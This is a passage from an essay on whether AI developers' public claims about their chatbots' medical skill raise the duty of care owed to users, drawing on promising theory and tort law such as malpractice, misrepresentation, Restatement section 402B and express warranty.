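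Another objection is that Scanlon's account of promises is circular. A promise seems to assure the listener only if the speaker is already obliged to keep it, and the speaker seems to be obliged only once the listener feels assured. Van Roojen replies in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe* that the assurance and the obligation can arise together. Whether or not he is right, the problem affects only fidelity, because a careless speaker can mislead people who have never thought about the speaker's obligations.

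Fidelity would help users most if it applied, because they would then be owed the expert performance itself. But the speaker must know that the listener wants assurance and aim to provide it, and each must know that the other understands all this. Although van Roojen points out that the principle can apply without a promise, a mass announcement will rarely meet those conditions. Thomson makes a similar point by imagining that she advertises in the *Boston Globe*, inviting everyone in the area to rely on her going to bed before midnight. She doubts that she has given all of them her word, since some will never see the advertisement and others won't care. The case for fidelity is stronger when a user reads a comparison with doctors and then types in a symptom, because asking the question looks like accepting the invitation. But the company doesn't know that this person read the announcement,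 and it denies in its terms that it is giving any such assurance.

Lewinsohn (2021), in *Limited Assurance*, raises a further doubt. Jacob, a high school senior, reassures his worried father that he won't enlist in the army by explaining why he doesn't want to, but he makes no promise. Later his reasons change and he enlists. Lewinsohn thinks Jacob has not broken an obligation to his father, even though he meant to assure him and did. Similarly, a developer that publishes test results gives people reasons to expect good answers without promising them. The comparison is limited because Jacob is protecting his freedom to change his mind about his own life, and a developer has no similar interest in being wrong about its product. Still, Scanlon's principles support a duty to check claims, correct them and make up for losses much better than they support a duty to deliver what an expert would.

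### Duties that do not depend on claims

According to *The Vulnerability Principle*, an online commentary on Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Goodin thinks that people have special responsibilities to protect others to the extent that those others are vulnerable to their choices or depend on them. The same commentator explains in *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* that Goodin mainly argues against the idea that people take on their special responsibilities voluntarily. Goodin accepts that promises bind, but *Promises and Contracts* quotes him as saying that they bind because of "the vulnerabilities that those commitments engender".

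On this view, a developer owes care to someone who asks about chest pain because that person may act on the answer, and it would owe the same care if it had never advertised. Negligence law starts from a similar idea. Under *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the basis of the modern law, people owe a duty of care to anyone they can foresee injuring, regardless of what they have told that person.

Capability claims can still matter on Goodin's view. If a claim persuades people to stop seeing their doctors, it makes them more vulnerable, and the developer's responsibility grows. The two views give different answers when users' vulnerability doesn't match the developer's claims. For example, a company might release a very capable chatbot with an empty text box and no description. Word spreads that it is good at medicine, thousands of people stop seeing their doctors, and the chatbot gives one of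 them a dangerous answer. The four-step argument doesn't apply, because the company claimed nothing. Goodin would probably say that the company owes its users as much as a boastful competitor would owe them.

A defender of the argument could say that offering a text box that answers any question itself invites reliance. This is somewhat plausible, since people feel betrayed when a scheduling app fails them, even if they remember none of its advertising. But if releasing a product counts as a claim, every developer makes one, and premise 3 no longer explains why some developers owe more than others. The defender would do better to concede that claims are only one source of demanding duties.

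Goodin's view also leaves it unclear how much care is due. A student might post a free symptom checker that people in a remote region with no doctors come to depend on completely. They are more vulnerable than most ChatGPT users, but it seems harsh to expect hospital-grade testing from the student. Goodin can answer that responsibility also depends on a person's ability to help, and the student's is small. That excuses the student from such testing, but it doesn't settle what standard a large company with plenty of money should meet. A public claim at least provides a standard that the company chose for itself.

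### Identical software with different labels

The best case for premise 3 compares two products that differ only in what the developer claims about them. Suppose a company sells the same medical software under two names. It advertises "Party Doctor" for silly diagnoses among friends, and "Pocket Consultant" as having the judgment of a hospital physician. A buyer of each types in the same symptoms of appendicitis, and both get the advice to take an antacid and go to bed. Most people would think the buyer of Pocket Consultant has grounds for complaint that the other buyer lacks.

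But the company wrote the software only once, so it can't have built one copy carefully and the other carelessly. If the copies differ only in their labels, perhaps the complaint is only about false advertising. The natural reply is that whether someone made a thing carefully enough depends on what they offered it for. A rope can be good enough for tying back curtains, but anyone who sells it for climbing should first check that it can stop a fall.

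The seller could have acted properly either by making the rope stronger or by selling it for curtains. The case therefore shows that the claim and the product have to match, not that the product had to be better. Once a climber has fallen, though, the seller can no longer choose between those options. Since the seller offered the rope for climbing, it is fair to ask whether it was fit for climbing.

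The toy label also has limits. If the company learned from its records that thousands of people were asking Party Doctor about real pains, it could not keep treating them all as if they were using it for fun. Their vulnerability would give the company a reason to act, even though it had not invited them to rely on the answers.

### People who never saw the claim, or never believed it

A father reads a developer's claim that its chatbot matches paediatricians, then follows the chatbot's advice about his three-year-old daughter's fever. The girl has not read the claim or accepted any invitation to rely on it. On Thomson's account, only the father has a claim against the developer, and van Roojen likewise treats fidelity as a duty to the person whose expectations the speaker raised. It would be absurd if the developer owed the girl less than her father. The argument can avoid this result if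 premise 2 covers everyone whom the invited reliance foreseeably endangers. It loses little by this change, since the developer's claim still explains why nobody called a doctor.

Suppose a neighbour with a sick child uses the same chatbot, has never heard any claim about it, and gets the same bad answer. If claims fix the standard, the answer fell short for the father but perhaps not for the neighbour. That result is reasonable if the question is whom the company misled. But a developer can't train and test its system to one standard for people who have seen its advertisements and another for everyone else. If it has told the public to expect a paediatrician's standard, it has good reason to aim for that standard for all users, including the neighbour. It is harder to say whether the neighbour could complain in his own right if the company fell short. Goodin's principle suggests that he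 could, because he depended on the answer as much as the father did.

Someone who knew that a claim was exaggerated has a weaker complaint. In another of Thomson's examples, she swears to someone that she will eat her spinach at dinner, and he replies that he doesn't believe her. He has refused her invitation to rely on her, so if he then bets that she will eat the spinach, he does so at his own risk. Similarly, a doctor who knows that a developer rigged its benchmark but uses the chatbot on herself anyway can't say that the benchmark misled her.

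Most sceptics, however, only discount a claim. A user who hears "better than doctors" may think "probably as good as a nurse" and rely on the system to that extent. If it turns out to be much worse than a nurse, the exaggeration still did harm. A rule under which companies owe less the less people believe them is also flawed, because it would protect companies with a reputation for exaggeration. In *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, Encarnacion (2024) makes the related criticism that Scanlon's theory wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises. Premise 2 can avoid part of the problem, because a speaker can be careless about the truth whether or not a particular listener is fooled. But that makes the carelessness a general fault and doesn't give the unconvinced listener a special complaint.

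### An honest error rate

Another developer prints an accurate warning beside the text box that, in tests with members of the public, the system failed to recommend urgent care in 8 of every 100 emergencies. A user reads this and asks about a pain in her chest. It is an emergency, but the system doesn't recommend urgent care. Lewinsohn discusses a similarly limited assurance, in which a friend won't promise to keep a secret but says he probably will. Lewinsohn assumes that this would not trigger the duty of fidelity. If the friend later tells the secret, he hasn't gone back on anything he said, and the developer hasn't either.

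Premise 3 handles this case well, but it implies that a developer could admit that its product misses half of all emergencies and owe users nothing better. Clatterbuck and colleagues ask whether it would be responsible to offer an AI financial assistant that might put all of a client's money into lottery tickets, even if the client had chosen a high-risk option. They think informed users take on some of the responsibility, but that developers may sometimes have to rule out unreasonable options.

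The best defence of a developer that is candid about a mediocre tool is that the tool may still be better than anything else its users have. This defence is strong when the alternative is a search engine and the developer has done what it reasonably can, but weak when the developer found a failure in testing and could easily have fixed it. Because users are vulnerable, the developer owes them a minimum level of care that no label can remove. Premise 3 should therefore be that a claim can raise the required level of care, not that it sets the level.

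### The weakest premise

Premise 3 is the weakest of the three, and limiting its claim in this way solves only part of the problem. "The standard of a physician" is also ambiguous, since it can mean careful testing before release or a competent answer to each question. Premise 2 supports only a duty to test, but the conclusion requires a competent answer to each question. If a developer's tests on real users showed that its system protected them as well as physicians do, the developer would have taken all the care premise 2 requires, even if the system then missed one clot.

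A more defensible conclusion is that developers who invite people to use their system instead of an expert must do what they reasonably can to protect those people as well as they would be protected with the expert, or tell them plainly that they are not. The duty should cover only the tasks the developer made claims about, since competence at one task is no evidence of competence at another. A developer that compares its system's written answers with an expert's is not offering to examine anyone, although it should expect some readers to miss the difference.

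Scanlon and Thomson would disagree about the user whose clot the well-tested system missed. Under Scanlon's Principles D and L, that user has no complaint, because the developer did not mislead anyone deliberately or carelessly. Thomson is stricter, and thinks people who give their word can owe compensation even for an honest mistake. But in her view the listener has a claim only to the truth of what the speaker asserted. A developer that told users every answer would be as good as a physician's has therefore broken its word, however carefully it tested the system. If it reported only how a panel rated the answers overall, the user has no claim.

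## Professing a skill and being judged by its standard

Long before anyone sold software, courts tied the care people owe to the skill they profess. The usual American statement of the rule is section 299A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965). The Restatement is a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It doesn't bind courts, but many courts adopt its rules. Under section 299A, anyone who undertakes to provide services in a profession or trade must use the skill and knowledge that its members in good standing normally have in similar communities. The rule covers plumbers and pilots as well as surgeons. It sets a minimum rather than an average, so a surgeon can be less skilled than most surgeons and still meet it.

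The default does not apply if the person "represents that he has greater or less skill or knowledge", so what people say about their own ability can raise or lower the standard. In *Duffey Law Office, S.C. v. Tank Transport, Inc* (1995), a trial court had awarded a law firm its fees from a transport company and dismissed the company's counterclaim for malpractice. The Court of Appeals of Wisconsin held that a lawyer who tells a client he has more expertise than the average Wisconsin lawyer must meet the standard he has claimed. In *Hartig v. Francois* (1997), a couple had hired Curt Francois to build a retaining wall. The trial court held him liable for lacking the skill of the retaining-wall trade, but the Iowa Supreme Court reversed, holding that he had no duty to build like a specialist.

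OpenAI has arguably represented itself as having both greater skill, in its June 2026 comparison with physicians, and less, in its terms of use. Section 299A has no rule for someone who does both at once. The Institute's commentary adds a limit, that people who profess superior skill owe it to those to whom they professed it. On that wording, a father who read that a chatbot matches paediatricians could hold the developer to the claim, but a neighbour who never saw it could not.

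### A jeweller, a householder and a herbalist

English judges developed a similar rule in their own cases. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury to compare the doctor with an ordinarily skilled person "exercising and professing to have that special skill". *The Standard of Care Applicable to Practitioners of Alternative Medicine* (2001), an article in a Singapore law journal, traces how courts have applied that standard to people outside the recognised professions.

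In *Philips v William Whiteley* (1938), a woman developed an infection after a jeweller pierced her ears. The court held that, even if the piercing had caused the infection, it was unreasonable to expect a jeweller to work to a surgeon's standards. In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), Cooper, a householder, had fitted a new handle to his back door. A visiting tradesman pulled the door hard to shut it, the handle came off, and he fell. An expert testified that Cooper should have used longer screws. The Court of Appeal judged Cooper by the standard of a reasonably skilled amateur carpenter and found that he had been careful enough.

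Jewellers commonly pierced ears, and householders commonly mend their own doors, so both cases help a developer less than they appear to if its defence is that its chatbot is not a doctor. In a Malaysian case from 1996, a traditional eye healer operated twice on a patient, who lost the sight in his right eye. The court held the healer liable because the operations needed a trained surgeon, even though he had never claimed to be one. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, Lord Justice Mustill likewise refused to lower the standard for inexperienced hospital doctors, because in his view the duty depends on the task someone takes on.

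A court that followed this approach would look at what the chatbot was doing. A pharmacist or a good website, and not only a doctor, can explain what a blood test measures. Winters says ChatGPT told him that his tender groin was "not something dangerous". Such a statement is a clinical judgement, and seems closer to the eye surgery than to the ear piercing. The developer's claims would then matter mainly as evidence of which tasks it had taken on.

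The English High Court faced a harder problem in *Shakoor v Situ*, reported in 2001. Abdul Shakoor, a healthy man of 32, had harmless fatty lumps under his skin, which Western medicine could treat only by surgery. He went to Kang Situ, who had trained for five years in China in traditional and modern medicine but had no qualification to practise as a doctor in Britain. Situ gave him ten sachets of herbs to boil and drink. After nine doses Shakoor became very sick, and he died of liver failure in January 1995, three days after a transplant. Experts on both sides agreed that the herbs had probably caused a rare and unpredictable reaction.

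Lawyers for Shakoor's widow wanted the judge to hold Situ to the standards of both orthodox doctors and herbalists. They pointed to warnings in *The Lancet* and other journals, none of which Situ had read. Situ's lawyers wanted him judged by herbalists' standards alone. His Chinese textbooks described the remedy as completely safe. The judge, Bernard Livesey, accepted neither position. He thought that a patient who had chosen to reject orthodox doctors could hardly complain that he had not received their standard of care. But a herbalist in Britain practises alongside orthodox medicine, so tradition was not enough to show that a remedy was safe. The herbalist also had to make sure, personally or through an association, that the medical journals contained nothing that should change his prescribing. Situ still won, because the reported risk was too small to have obliged even a careful general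 practitioner to stop prescribing the herbs or to warn about them.

Livesey's compromise would suit chatbots in one respect, because a developer that had to follow the medical journals could not plead ignorance of the tests they now publish of how chatbots fail. In one such study, ChatGPT Health rated emergencies as less urgent than they were. His point about the patient's choice fits less well. Someone who sees a herbalist has chosen a different kind of medicine, whereas ChatGPT's users expect the ordinary kind, and OpenAI has told them that ChatGPT's answers compare well with those of ordinary physicians.

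English law also gives less weight than section 299A to claims of superior skill. In *Wimpey Construction UK Ltd v D V Poole* (1984), a firm had professed more than the usual skill of its profession, but the judge still applied the standard of an ordinary competent practitioner. On that authority, a developer that claims its product outperforms doctors would be held, at most, to the standard of a competent doctor. One practical argument for this limit is that a court can call a physician to describe what competent physicians do, but would struggle to find anyone who could describe what a better-than-physician answer should have contained.

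### Computer suppliers as professionals

American courts have rarely treated programmers as professionals. Kaner (1996), in *Computer Malpractice*, counted between one and five successful malpractice suits over computers nationwide, depending on what one includes. The clearest is the Indiana Court of Appeals' *Data Processing Services, Inc. v. L.H. Smith Oil Corp* (1986). Smith had hired Data Processing Services (DPS) to write an accounting system for its new IBM computer. The system did not work properly, Smith refused to pay the last bill of $7,166.25, and the two companies sued each other.

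The trial court treated the program as goods. The appeals court disagreed, because Smith had paid for DPS's knowledge and skill, and the tapes or disks that carried the program were incidental. It found the arrangement "more analogous to a client seeking a lawyer's advice" than to buying seed corn or soap. The court held that people who "hold themselves out to the world as possessing skill" in a trade imply that they have the skill and diligence that well-informed members of that trade ordinarily have, and it applied this principle to programmers. DPS had claimed to have the necessary expertise when it knew it did not.

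The judgment helps ChatGPT's users less than the quotation suggests. The court was enforcing an implied promise in a contract for custom work, which it distinguished from "generally-available standardized software". ChatGPT more closely resembles the standardized software, even though each user gets a different answer.

In *Diversified Graphics, Ltd. v. Ray J. Groves* (1989), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit applied a professional standard in a negligence suit. Diversified Graphics, a screen printer and clothing manufacturer, knew little about computers and hired the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney to help it get a data processing system. Diversified said the firm promised a "turnkey" system, which staff could run without much training. The system Diversified received was hard to use and did not meet its needs. The jury put the loss from negligence at $150,000 and assigned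 55% of the fault to the accountants, who therefore owed $82,500.

The Eighth Circuit upheld the award. It applied a professional standard because Diversified had paid for superior knowledge, and it drew much of that standard from the firm's own practice guidelines. Those guidelines incorporated the accounting profession's standards for consulting, which require a consultant to plan adequately and tell the client of any reservations about the expected benefits. The court also took the word "turnkey" to imply that whoever procured the system had to specify the customer's needs in detail, scrutinise vendors, test the new system by running it in parallel with the old, and supply good instructions, because staff would have little else to rely on.

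That reasoning comes closest in these cases to judging care by a capability claim. The promise of a system that would simply run determined which precautions a competent consultant should have taken. By analogy, a company that offers the public physician-level advice on emergencies should have tested that advice with members of the public before release. The analogy isn't exact, because Diversified was one client with a consultant working for it, while OpenAI has millions of users it has never met.

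Most courts disagreed. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a salesman had studied a company's operations and recommended a computer that never performed several of the promised functions. The federal court in New Jersey found a breach of contract but refused to create a tort of computer malpractice. It said an activity does not carry greater liability just because it is "technically complex and important to the business community". A New York court also refused in *RKB Enterprises v. Ernst & Young* (1992). That decision is hard to reconcile with *Diversified Graphics*, which involved the same accounting firm under an earlier name and much the same service.

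*Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992) contains a better reason for refusing. The court reasoned that clients trust professionals more than ordinary sellers because codes of ethics and state licensing hold professionals to higher standards. Where no such code binds the seller, "such a trust is unwarranted". This is a sensible warning to a hospital buying a billing system, but it is less persuasive when the seller has worked to create the trust, as a developer does when it publishes a comparison with physicians, because the developer would be arguing that its customers should not have believed its own claims.

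A court that rejects a malpractice claim can still let an injured customer sue on other grounds. Chatlos won on its contract, and in *Invacare v. Sperry* the court allowed an ordinary negligence claim that no reasonable person would have recommended such an inadequate system. Kaner explains that customers still wanted the malpractice label because courts may enforce a contractual cap on damages in an ordinary negligence case, but refuse to do so in a malpractice case because such a cap offends public policy. A malpractice claim would be a natural way for free users to challenge OpenAI's $100 cap on their damages.

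Nearly all these customers had lost only money, which limits what the cases can show about injuries. In *Rockport Pharmacy, Inc. v. Digital Simplistics, Inc.* (1995), the Eighth Circuit overturned a $56,000 negligence award to a pharmacy whose computer system had failed. Under Missouri law, people who suffer only economic loss normally have to sue in contract. The law makes an exception for negligent professional services, but the pharmacy had not alleged a breach of any professional standard and had mainly bought goods. The system's functions included screening for dangerous drug interactions. If it had missed one and a patient had been poisoned as a result, the economic loss rule would not have protected the supplier.

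### Building like an engineer or answering like a doctor

None of the courts in these business cases had to decide whether a program's advice was as good as a professional's. Gerstner (1993), in *Liability Issues with Artificial Intelligence Software*, considered programs that were meant to give advice of that quality. They were called "expert systems", a name that is itself a capability claim. An expert system applies rules taken from human specialists, for example to suggest a diagnosis from a list of symptoms. According to Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, Gerstner thought that a software vendor plainly owes its customers a duty of care, and that an expert system should be held to the standard of an expert, or at least of a professional.

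An expert's standard could mean that of an expert in building software or an expert in medicine. Most of the breaches on Gerstner's list, as Kingston reports it, are failures to build or maintain the software properly, such as errors the developer could have detected, an inadequate knowledge base, poor warnings, and outdated medical or other knowledge. Yet the reason for demanding an expert's standard is that customers expect expert advice.

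The ambiguity did less harm with expert systems, because the advice came from identifiable people. Kingston also describes a proposal by Mykytyn and colleagues, who compared developers to hospitals that courts had held liable for choosing incompetent physicians. Under that proposal, a developer could meet the standard by taking its rules from licensed specialists. A language model, however, learns from enormous amounts of text, and no particular physician supplied its answer about a swollen calf. A carefully tested model can still give a terrible answer, and an untested one can give a wrong answer that any competent doctor could have given. A court that compared only the answer with a doctor's would find no fault with the untested model's developer, even though it had worked carelessly.

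Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) focuses on the engineers. He points out that malpractice law demands extra skill and also changes who sets the standard. A jury in an ordinary negligence case can decide that a whole industry has been careless, but in a malpractice case it can decide only whether the defendant departed from the profession's customary practice. Choi thinks an occupation should get this treatment if its work depends on uncertain judgements, bad outcomes are unavoidable even when people do the work well, and society needs the service anyway.

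He finds the first two conditions largely met. Engineers often choose the learning algorithm, training settings and data by trial and error, and even competent modelling produces some harmful results. But in 2024 he thought AI services had not become essential, so he preferred strict liability for the time being. In future, he would apply the malpractice standard to work that still depends on contested judgement, and ordinary negligence where experts come to agree on good practice.

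Choi's third condition, that the service be essential, is a weaker reason for waiting now that 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, by OpenAI's count. Still, a popular service isn't necessarily essential. The law tolerates surgeons' unavoidable failures because patients would be worse off with no surgeons, whereas many ChatGPT users could call a nurse or a doctor instead. The best argument for calling ChatGPT essential is that some users can't.

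A professional standard might make lawsuits easier for AI companies to defend. In *AI Misfeasance or AI Malpractice?* (2024), a Jotwell review of Choi's article, Rebecca Crootof imagines a suit against OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT's output. OpenAI had itself described many of the risks in March 2023, so a jury free to decide what was reasonable might well find its precautions inadequate. Under a customary standard, OpenAI could reply that it was already doing more than most comparable companies. The Eighth Circuit made a similar point in *Diversified Graphics* when it called a breach of the professional standard "more exacting and difficult to prove" than ordinary carelessness. Kaner says instead that a breach is easier to prove because professional standards are higher and better documented. Kaner is probably right about accountants, who have written standards, and Crootof is probably right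 about AI developers, who in 2024 had few settled norms for releasing a model responsibly.

*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes creating those norms by requiring engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products. Engineers would have to train, follow technical and ethical rules specific to their field, and answer to a disciplinary body that could end their careers. Sharma's main example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced during the COVID-19 pandemic, some in four weeks. Reviewers found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested the tools, and judged none ready for patients, though hospitals were already using some. Sharma argues that in a licensed profession such errors would be malpractice, and that engineers could refuse an employer's order to release an unsafe product.

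Choi doubted that a professional standard suited AI engineers, partly because the field was young and had no agreed standards. Sharma replies that this is why the field needs a profession, since licensing bodies would force it to develop standards. That is a good answer about the future, but a court deciding Winters's case can't apply standards that nobody has written yet. Licensing also gives existing practitioners a way to keep competitors out, a risk that Sharma acknowledges and tries to limit. And it is unclear how much power a licence would give one engineer among the hundreds of people working on a model, when executives set the release date and the marketing department writes the claims.

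Neither proposal makes the standard depend on capability claims. An engineer would owe the same care whether the company advertised its chatbot as a toy or as a hospital consultant, unless the profession's rules required more testing for bolder claims. A section 299A argument would also be awkward here, because AI companies tell the public how good their products are but seldom how skilled their engineers are.

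### Advice with no adviser

The developer's claims play a more direct role when a court compares the product's answers with a doctor's. The court can ask whether a reasonably competent doctor who had received the same messages could have sent the same reply. It can do so without deciding whether the system has judgement, even though a chatbot has not attended medical school, holds no licence and cannot be cross-examined about its advice.

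In March 2018, a New Jersey appeals court allowed a cardiologist to testify that a software program fell below the medical standard of care. The law firm Holland & Knight (2018) describes the case, a suit over a patient's death. The cardiologist criticised the program, which a physician had created, for combining phendimetrazine and liothyronine, two drugs whose combined ill effects were well known. The trial court had rejected his opinion because he was not a software expert. The appeals court reversed that ruling but didn't decide whether the program met the standard. The court could also judge the physician who created the program, whereas a language model may have no doctor behind it.

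Without one, the company has to stand in as the practitioner. Kaner thought the law already allowed this. People who give bad medical care can face a malpractice suit whether or not they are doctors, and he predicted the same for a software company that claims to provide professional services and does so incompetently. He knew of no such suit, but in 1985 the Internal Revenue Service had ruled that the author of a tax program that goes beyond mechanical help is a tax preparer, whom it can fine for negligence. Tobey, in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, argued in 2018 that the pressure on courts was growing, because AI was starting to replace people who were themselves subject to malpractice law. (Whether the company may give medical advice at all is a separate question under licensing law.)

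A doctor's standard would not make the company guarantee correct answers. In *Greaves and Co (Contractors) Ltd v Baynham Meikle and Partners* (1975), Lord Denning explained that a professional normally promises reasonable care and skill, so that "The surgeon does not warrant that he will cure the patient." Likewise, the company would not breach the standard if its chatbot reasonably but wrongly suggested a pulled muscle. The standard could still be stricter than it sounds. A competent doctor with only typed messages to go on would often ask more questions or refuse to reassure the patient without an examination, whereas much of a chatbot's appeal is that it answers anyway.

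The company would also be responsible for rare lapses. A good record is no defence for a doctor who carelessly misses an obvious clot, and the same rule would apply to each of the chatbot's replies. If each of those 230 million people asked one question a week, and one reply in 100,000 was worse than any competent doctor would give, there would be 2,300 such replies a week. Only some would hurt anyone, but the company would be liable for those however well it had built the system, which is close to strict liability for the worst answers. A hospital that employs thousands of doctors already pays for each one's negligence, however carefully it hired them, which weakens any complaint that the rule is unfair to developers. Developers have a better objection when a system makes fewer serious mistakes than doctors do, because patients could be worse off if the rule made the system too expensive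 to offer. Some scholars would therefore compare an AI system with other AI systems instead of with doctors.

A bold claim to match doctors doesn't satisfy section 299A by itself, because the rule applies to people who undertake to provide a service. A surgeon who boasts at a party has professed a skill but has not taken on a patient, and a benchmark report is like that boast. Payment isn't essential. Kaner, a lawyer, says he risks a malpractice suit if he gives a stranger at a cocktail party a careless suggestion for free. It is much easier to argue that OpenAI has undertaken to advise a user who has connected their medical records at its invitation, described a swollen calf and received advice about it. The benchmark report is then evidence of how skilled that advice should have been.

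## Misrepresentation, warranty and disclaimers

A user harmed by a chatbot can also sue over the developer's capability claim itself, and the court then doesn't need to decide how a doctor would have answered.

Fraud is the most serious form of misrepresentation claim. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (2023, reproduced by Justia), the Supreme Court of Alabama listed its elements as a false representation of a material existing fact, the plaintiff's reasonable reliance on it, and resulting damage. Most courts also require that the speaker knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Carelessness is enough for negligent misrepresentation, but the plaintiff must also show that the speaker owed them a duty of care. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian decision about an airline's chatbot, Rivers (2024) listed the elements of negligent misrepresentation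 as a duty, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance, and resulting damage.

Suppose a developer announces that its chatbot recognises 99% of emergencies, and the true figure is 60%. If its staff had seen the true figure, the announcement was fraudulent. If they had never tested the chatbot on emergencies, it was negligent. If a hidden software fault had spoiled their otherwise sound test, the misrepresentation was innocent, and in most cases the user could at most undo any contract.

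An injured user could sue over the developer's claim about the product or over the product's own answer, such as ChatGPT's reassurance to Scott Winters about his tender groin. To sue over the claim, the user has to show that someone saw it and acted on it. Reliance is easier to show in a suit over the answer, where the developer's claim becomes evidence that relying on the answer was reasonable.

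### Physical injury and lost money

Under section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, anyone who negligently gives false information is liable for physical harm caused when someone reasonably acts on it. The speaker can be negligent in checking the information or in communicating it. Liability extends to third parties the speaker should expect to be endangered. The feverish girl could therefore sue if her father trusted a careless comparison of the chatbot with paediatricians, even though she never read it herself. The neighbour, who never heard the claim, would have to sue over the chatbot's answer instead.

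A California appeals court applied the same idea to a claim about testing in *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969). The publisher of *Good Housekeeping* had told readers it satisfied itself that products advertised in the magazine were good ones. A woman bought shoes that carried the magazine's seal, slipped on a vinyl floor and alleged that the shoes were dangerously slippery. The court let her sue the publisher for negligent misrepresentation, even though it had neither made nor sold the shoes. A developer that says physicians have tested its product could face a similar suit if the testing was careless.

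The rules are narrower for people who lose only money. Under section 552, someone who supplies false information in the course of business, for others to use in their business transactions, must take reasonable care. But they owe that care only to the people they mean to guide, or know the recipient means to guide, and only for the kind of transaction they mean to influence. Without that limit, a careless statement could make its author liable to everyone who relied on it. A developer that prepares an accuracy report for a hospital's purchasing committee could owe the hospital this duty. An investor who later finds the same figure on a website probably could not sue under section 552.

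In English law, a careless statement can create liability for purely financial loss if the speaker assumes responsibility towards someone who reasonably relies on their skill. The House of Lords established this rule in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency was about to place orders for a client, Easipower, and would have to pay for them itself if Easipower did not. The agency had its own bank ask Easipower's bank whether the company was sound. Easipower's bank replied favourably, for no fee and "without responsibility". Easipower collapsed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The agency's claim failed because the bank had disclaimed responsibility in its reply.

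### Sellers who are liable without fault

Section 402B of the Restatement is much tougher on sellers. It applies to anyone in the business of selling chattels (movable goods) who misrepresents to the public a material fact about their character or quality. If a consumer justifiably relies on the misrepresentation and is physically harmed as a result, the seller is liable even if it was honest and careful, and even if the consumer bought nothing from it. According to vLex's *Chapter 34*, part of a guide to Colorado law, the consumer also does not have to prove that the product was defective or unreasonably dangerous.

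In *Klages v. General Ordnance Equipment Corp* (1976), the Pennsylvania Superior Court adopted section 402B and upheld a $42,000 jury award against a manufacturer that had claimed in its leaflets that its mace would incapacitate an attacker instantly. John Klages worked nights at a motel. After a robber held him up in March 1968, he and a colleague read the leaflets, and the colleague bought one of the mace weapons from a local supplier. That September, Klages sprayed an armed robber beside the nose and ducked behind the cash register, but the robber followed him and shot him in the head, blinding his right eye. Klages did not have to prove how well a reasonable company would have made the spray, because the manufacturer's liability rested on its claim about what the spray would do.

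The idea goes back to *Baxter v. Ford Motor Co.* in the 1930s. Ford claimed in its sales literature that its cars had "shatter-proof" windshields, but a pebble broke Baxter's and blinded him in one eye. The Supreme Court of Washington held that it made no difference whether Ford knew the statement was false.

Under section 402B, the injured person need not be the one who relied on the misrepresentation. In the Restatement's commentary, a husband buys a car because of an advertisement, and his wife, who never saw the advertisement, is hurt while driving the car. She can sue because the advertisement influenced the purchase. If neither of them had known or cared about it, she could not sue under section 402B. The American Law Institute took no position on whether the section covers people who are not consumers of the product, such as a pedestrian the car hits.

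An AI company's liability would often depend on how it worded its claim. Suppose a company advertises that its symptom checker "always detects a stroke", and a buyer who trusts that claim goes to bed instead of to hospital after the checker misses one. The company would be liable under section 402B even if it had tested the product thoroughly. If it had accurately advertised that the checker caught 97% of strokes in a trial of 1,000 patients, the same miss would not make the advertisement false.

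The rule fits ChatGPT less naturally than a can of mace, because ChatGPT is an online service and many of its users pay nothing. According to vLex, Colorado's jury instructions may extend the rule to companies that lease products, which would bring it closer to covering subscriptions. A court would still have to treat software as a chattel and, for free users, treat giving it away as part of a business of selling it.

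### From "smartest" to 99.6%

A buyer can also treat a capability claim as part of the bargain. Section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model sales law that nearly every American state has adopted, covers statements of fact, promises and descriptions by the seller about the goods, as well as samples and models. Any of these creates an express warranty if it becomes "part of the basis of the bargain". The seller doesn't have to use the word "warranty" or intend to give one. A staged demonstration at a product launch could count as a sample. The buyer doesn't have to prove fault, but courts disagree about whether the buyer must prove reliance. They also disagree about how far the Code, which governs goods, applies to software.

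Section 2-313 excludes statements that are only the seller's opinion or praise, known as puffery. Courts usually ask whether anyone could check the statement, how specific it is, and whether the seller knew much more about the subject than the buyer. In *Berkebile v. Brantly Helicopter Corporation* (1975), discussed in *Klages*, Pennsylvania's highest court dismissed a helicopter maker's advertisements as puffing. The claim "shatter-proof", by contrast, can be checked, since a pebble strike could disprove it.

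Five real claims about AI, starting with the vaguest, fall at different points on this scale:

1. OpenAI called GPT-5 its "smartest" model when it launched in August 2025. This is puffery, because there is no agreed measure of smartness and buyers expect a company to praise its newest product.
2. At the same launch, Altman compared using GPT-5 to talking to a PhD-level expert on any subject. It is probably still puffery, since he was offering a loose comparison. A court might see it differently if a salesperson repeated it to a hospital that had asked whether the model could check drug interactions, because a doctorate is a definite qualification and the hospital would have asked a definite question.
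3. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". This is a statement of fact, because anyone can open the links and check them, and "free" leaves no room for exceptions. LexisNexis's best defence would be the narrow reading, that the links merely lead to real cases.
4. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that a panel of physicians had rated ChatGPT's answers above those that other physicians wrote. This is a factual statement about a test. It could amount to a warranty that the test took place as described, but hardly to one that the next answer will be as good as a doctor's.
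5. OpenAI also reported that doctors who tested 6,924 conversations with ChatGPT for Clinicians rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. This is the most definite of the five, and OpenAI could be liable if it had miscounted or had quietly picked easy conversations. But the figure also discloses failures, about 28 of them if doctors rated one response per conversation.

A more exact claim is easier to sue on but promises less. This gives developers a good reason to publish precise figures, which are more useful to readers than praise. But they do little to help a patient who gets one of the 28 bad answers, because the claim was true.

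### A delivery date with no plan behind it

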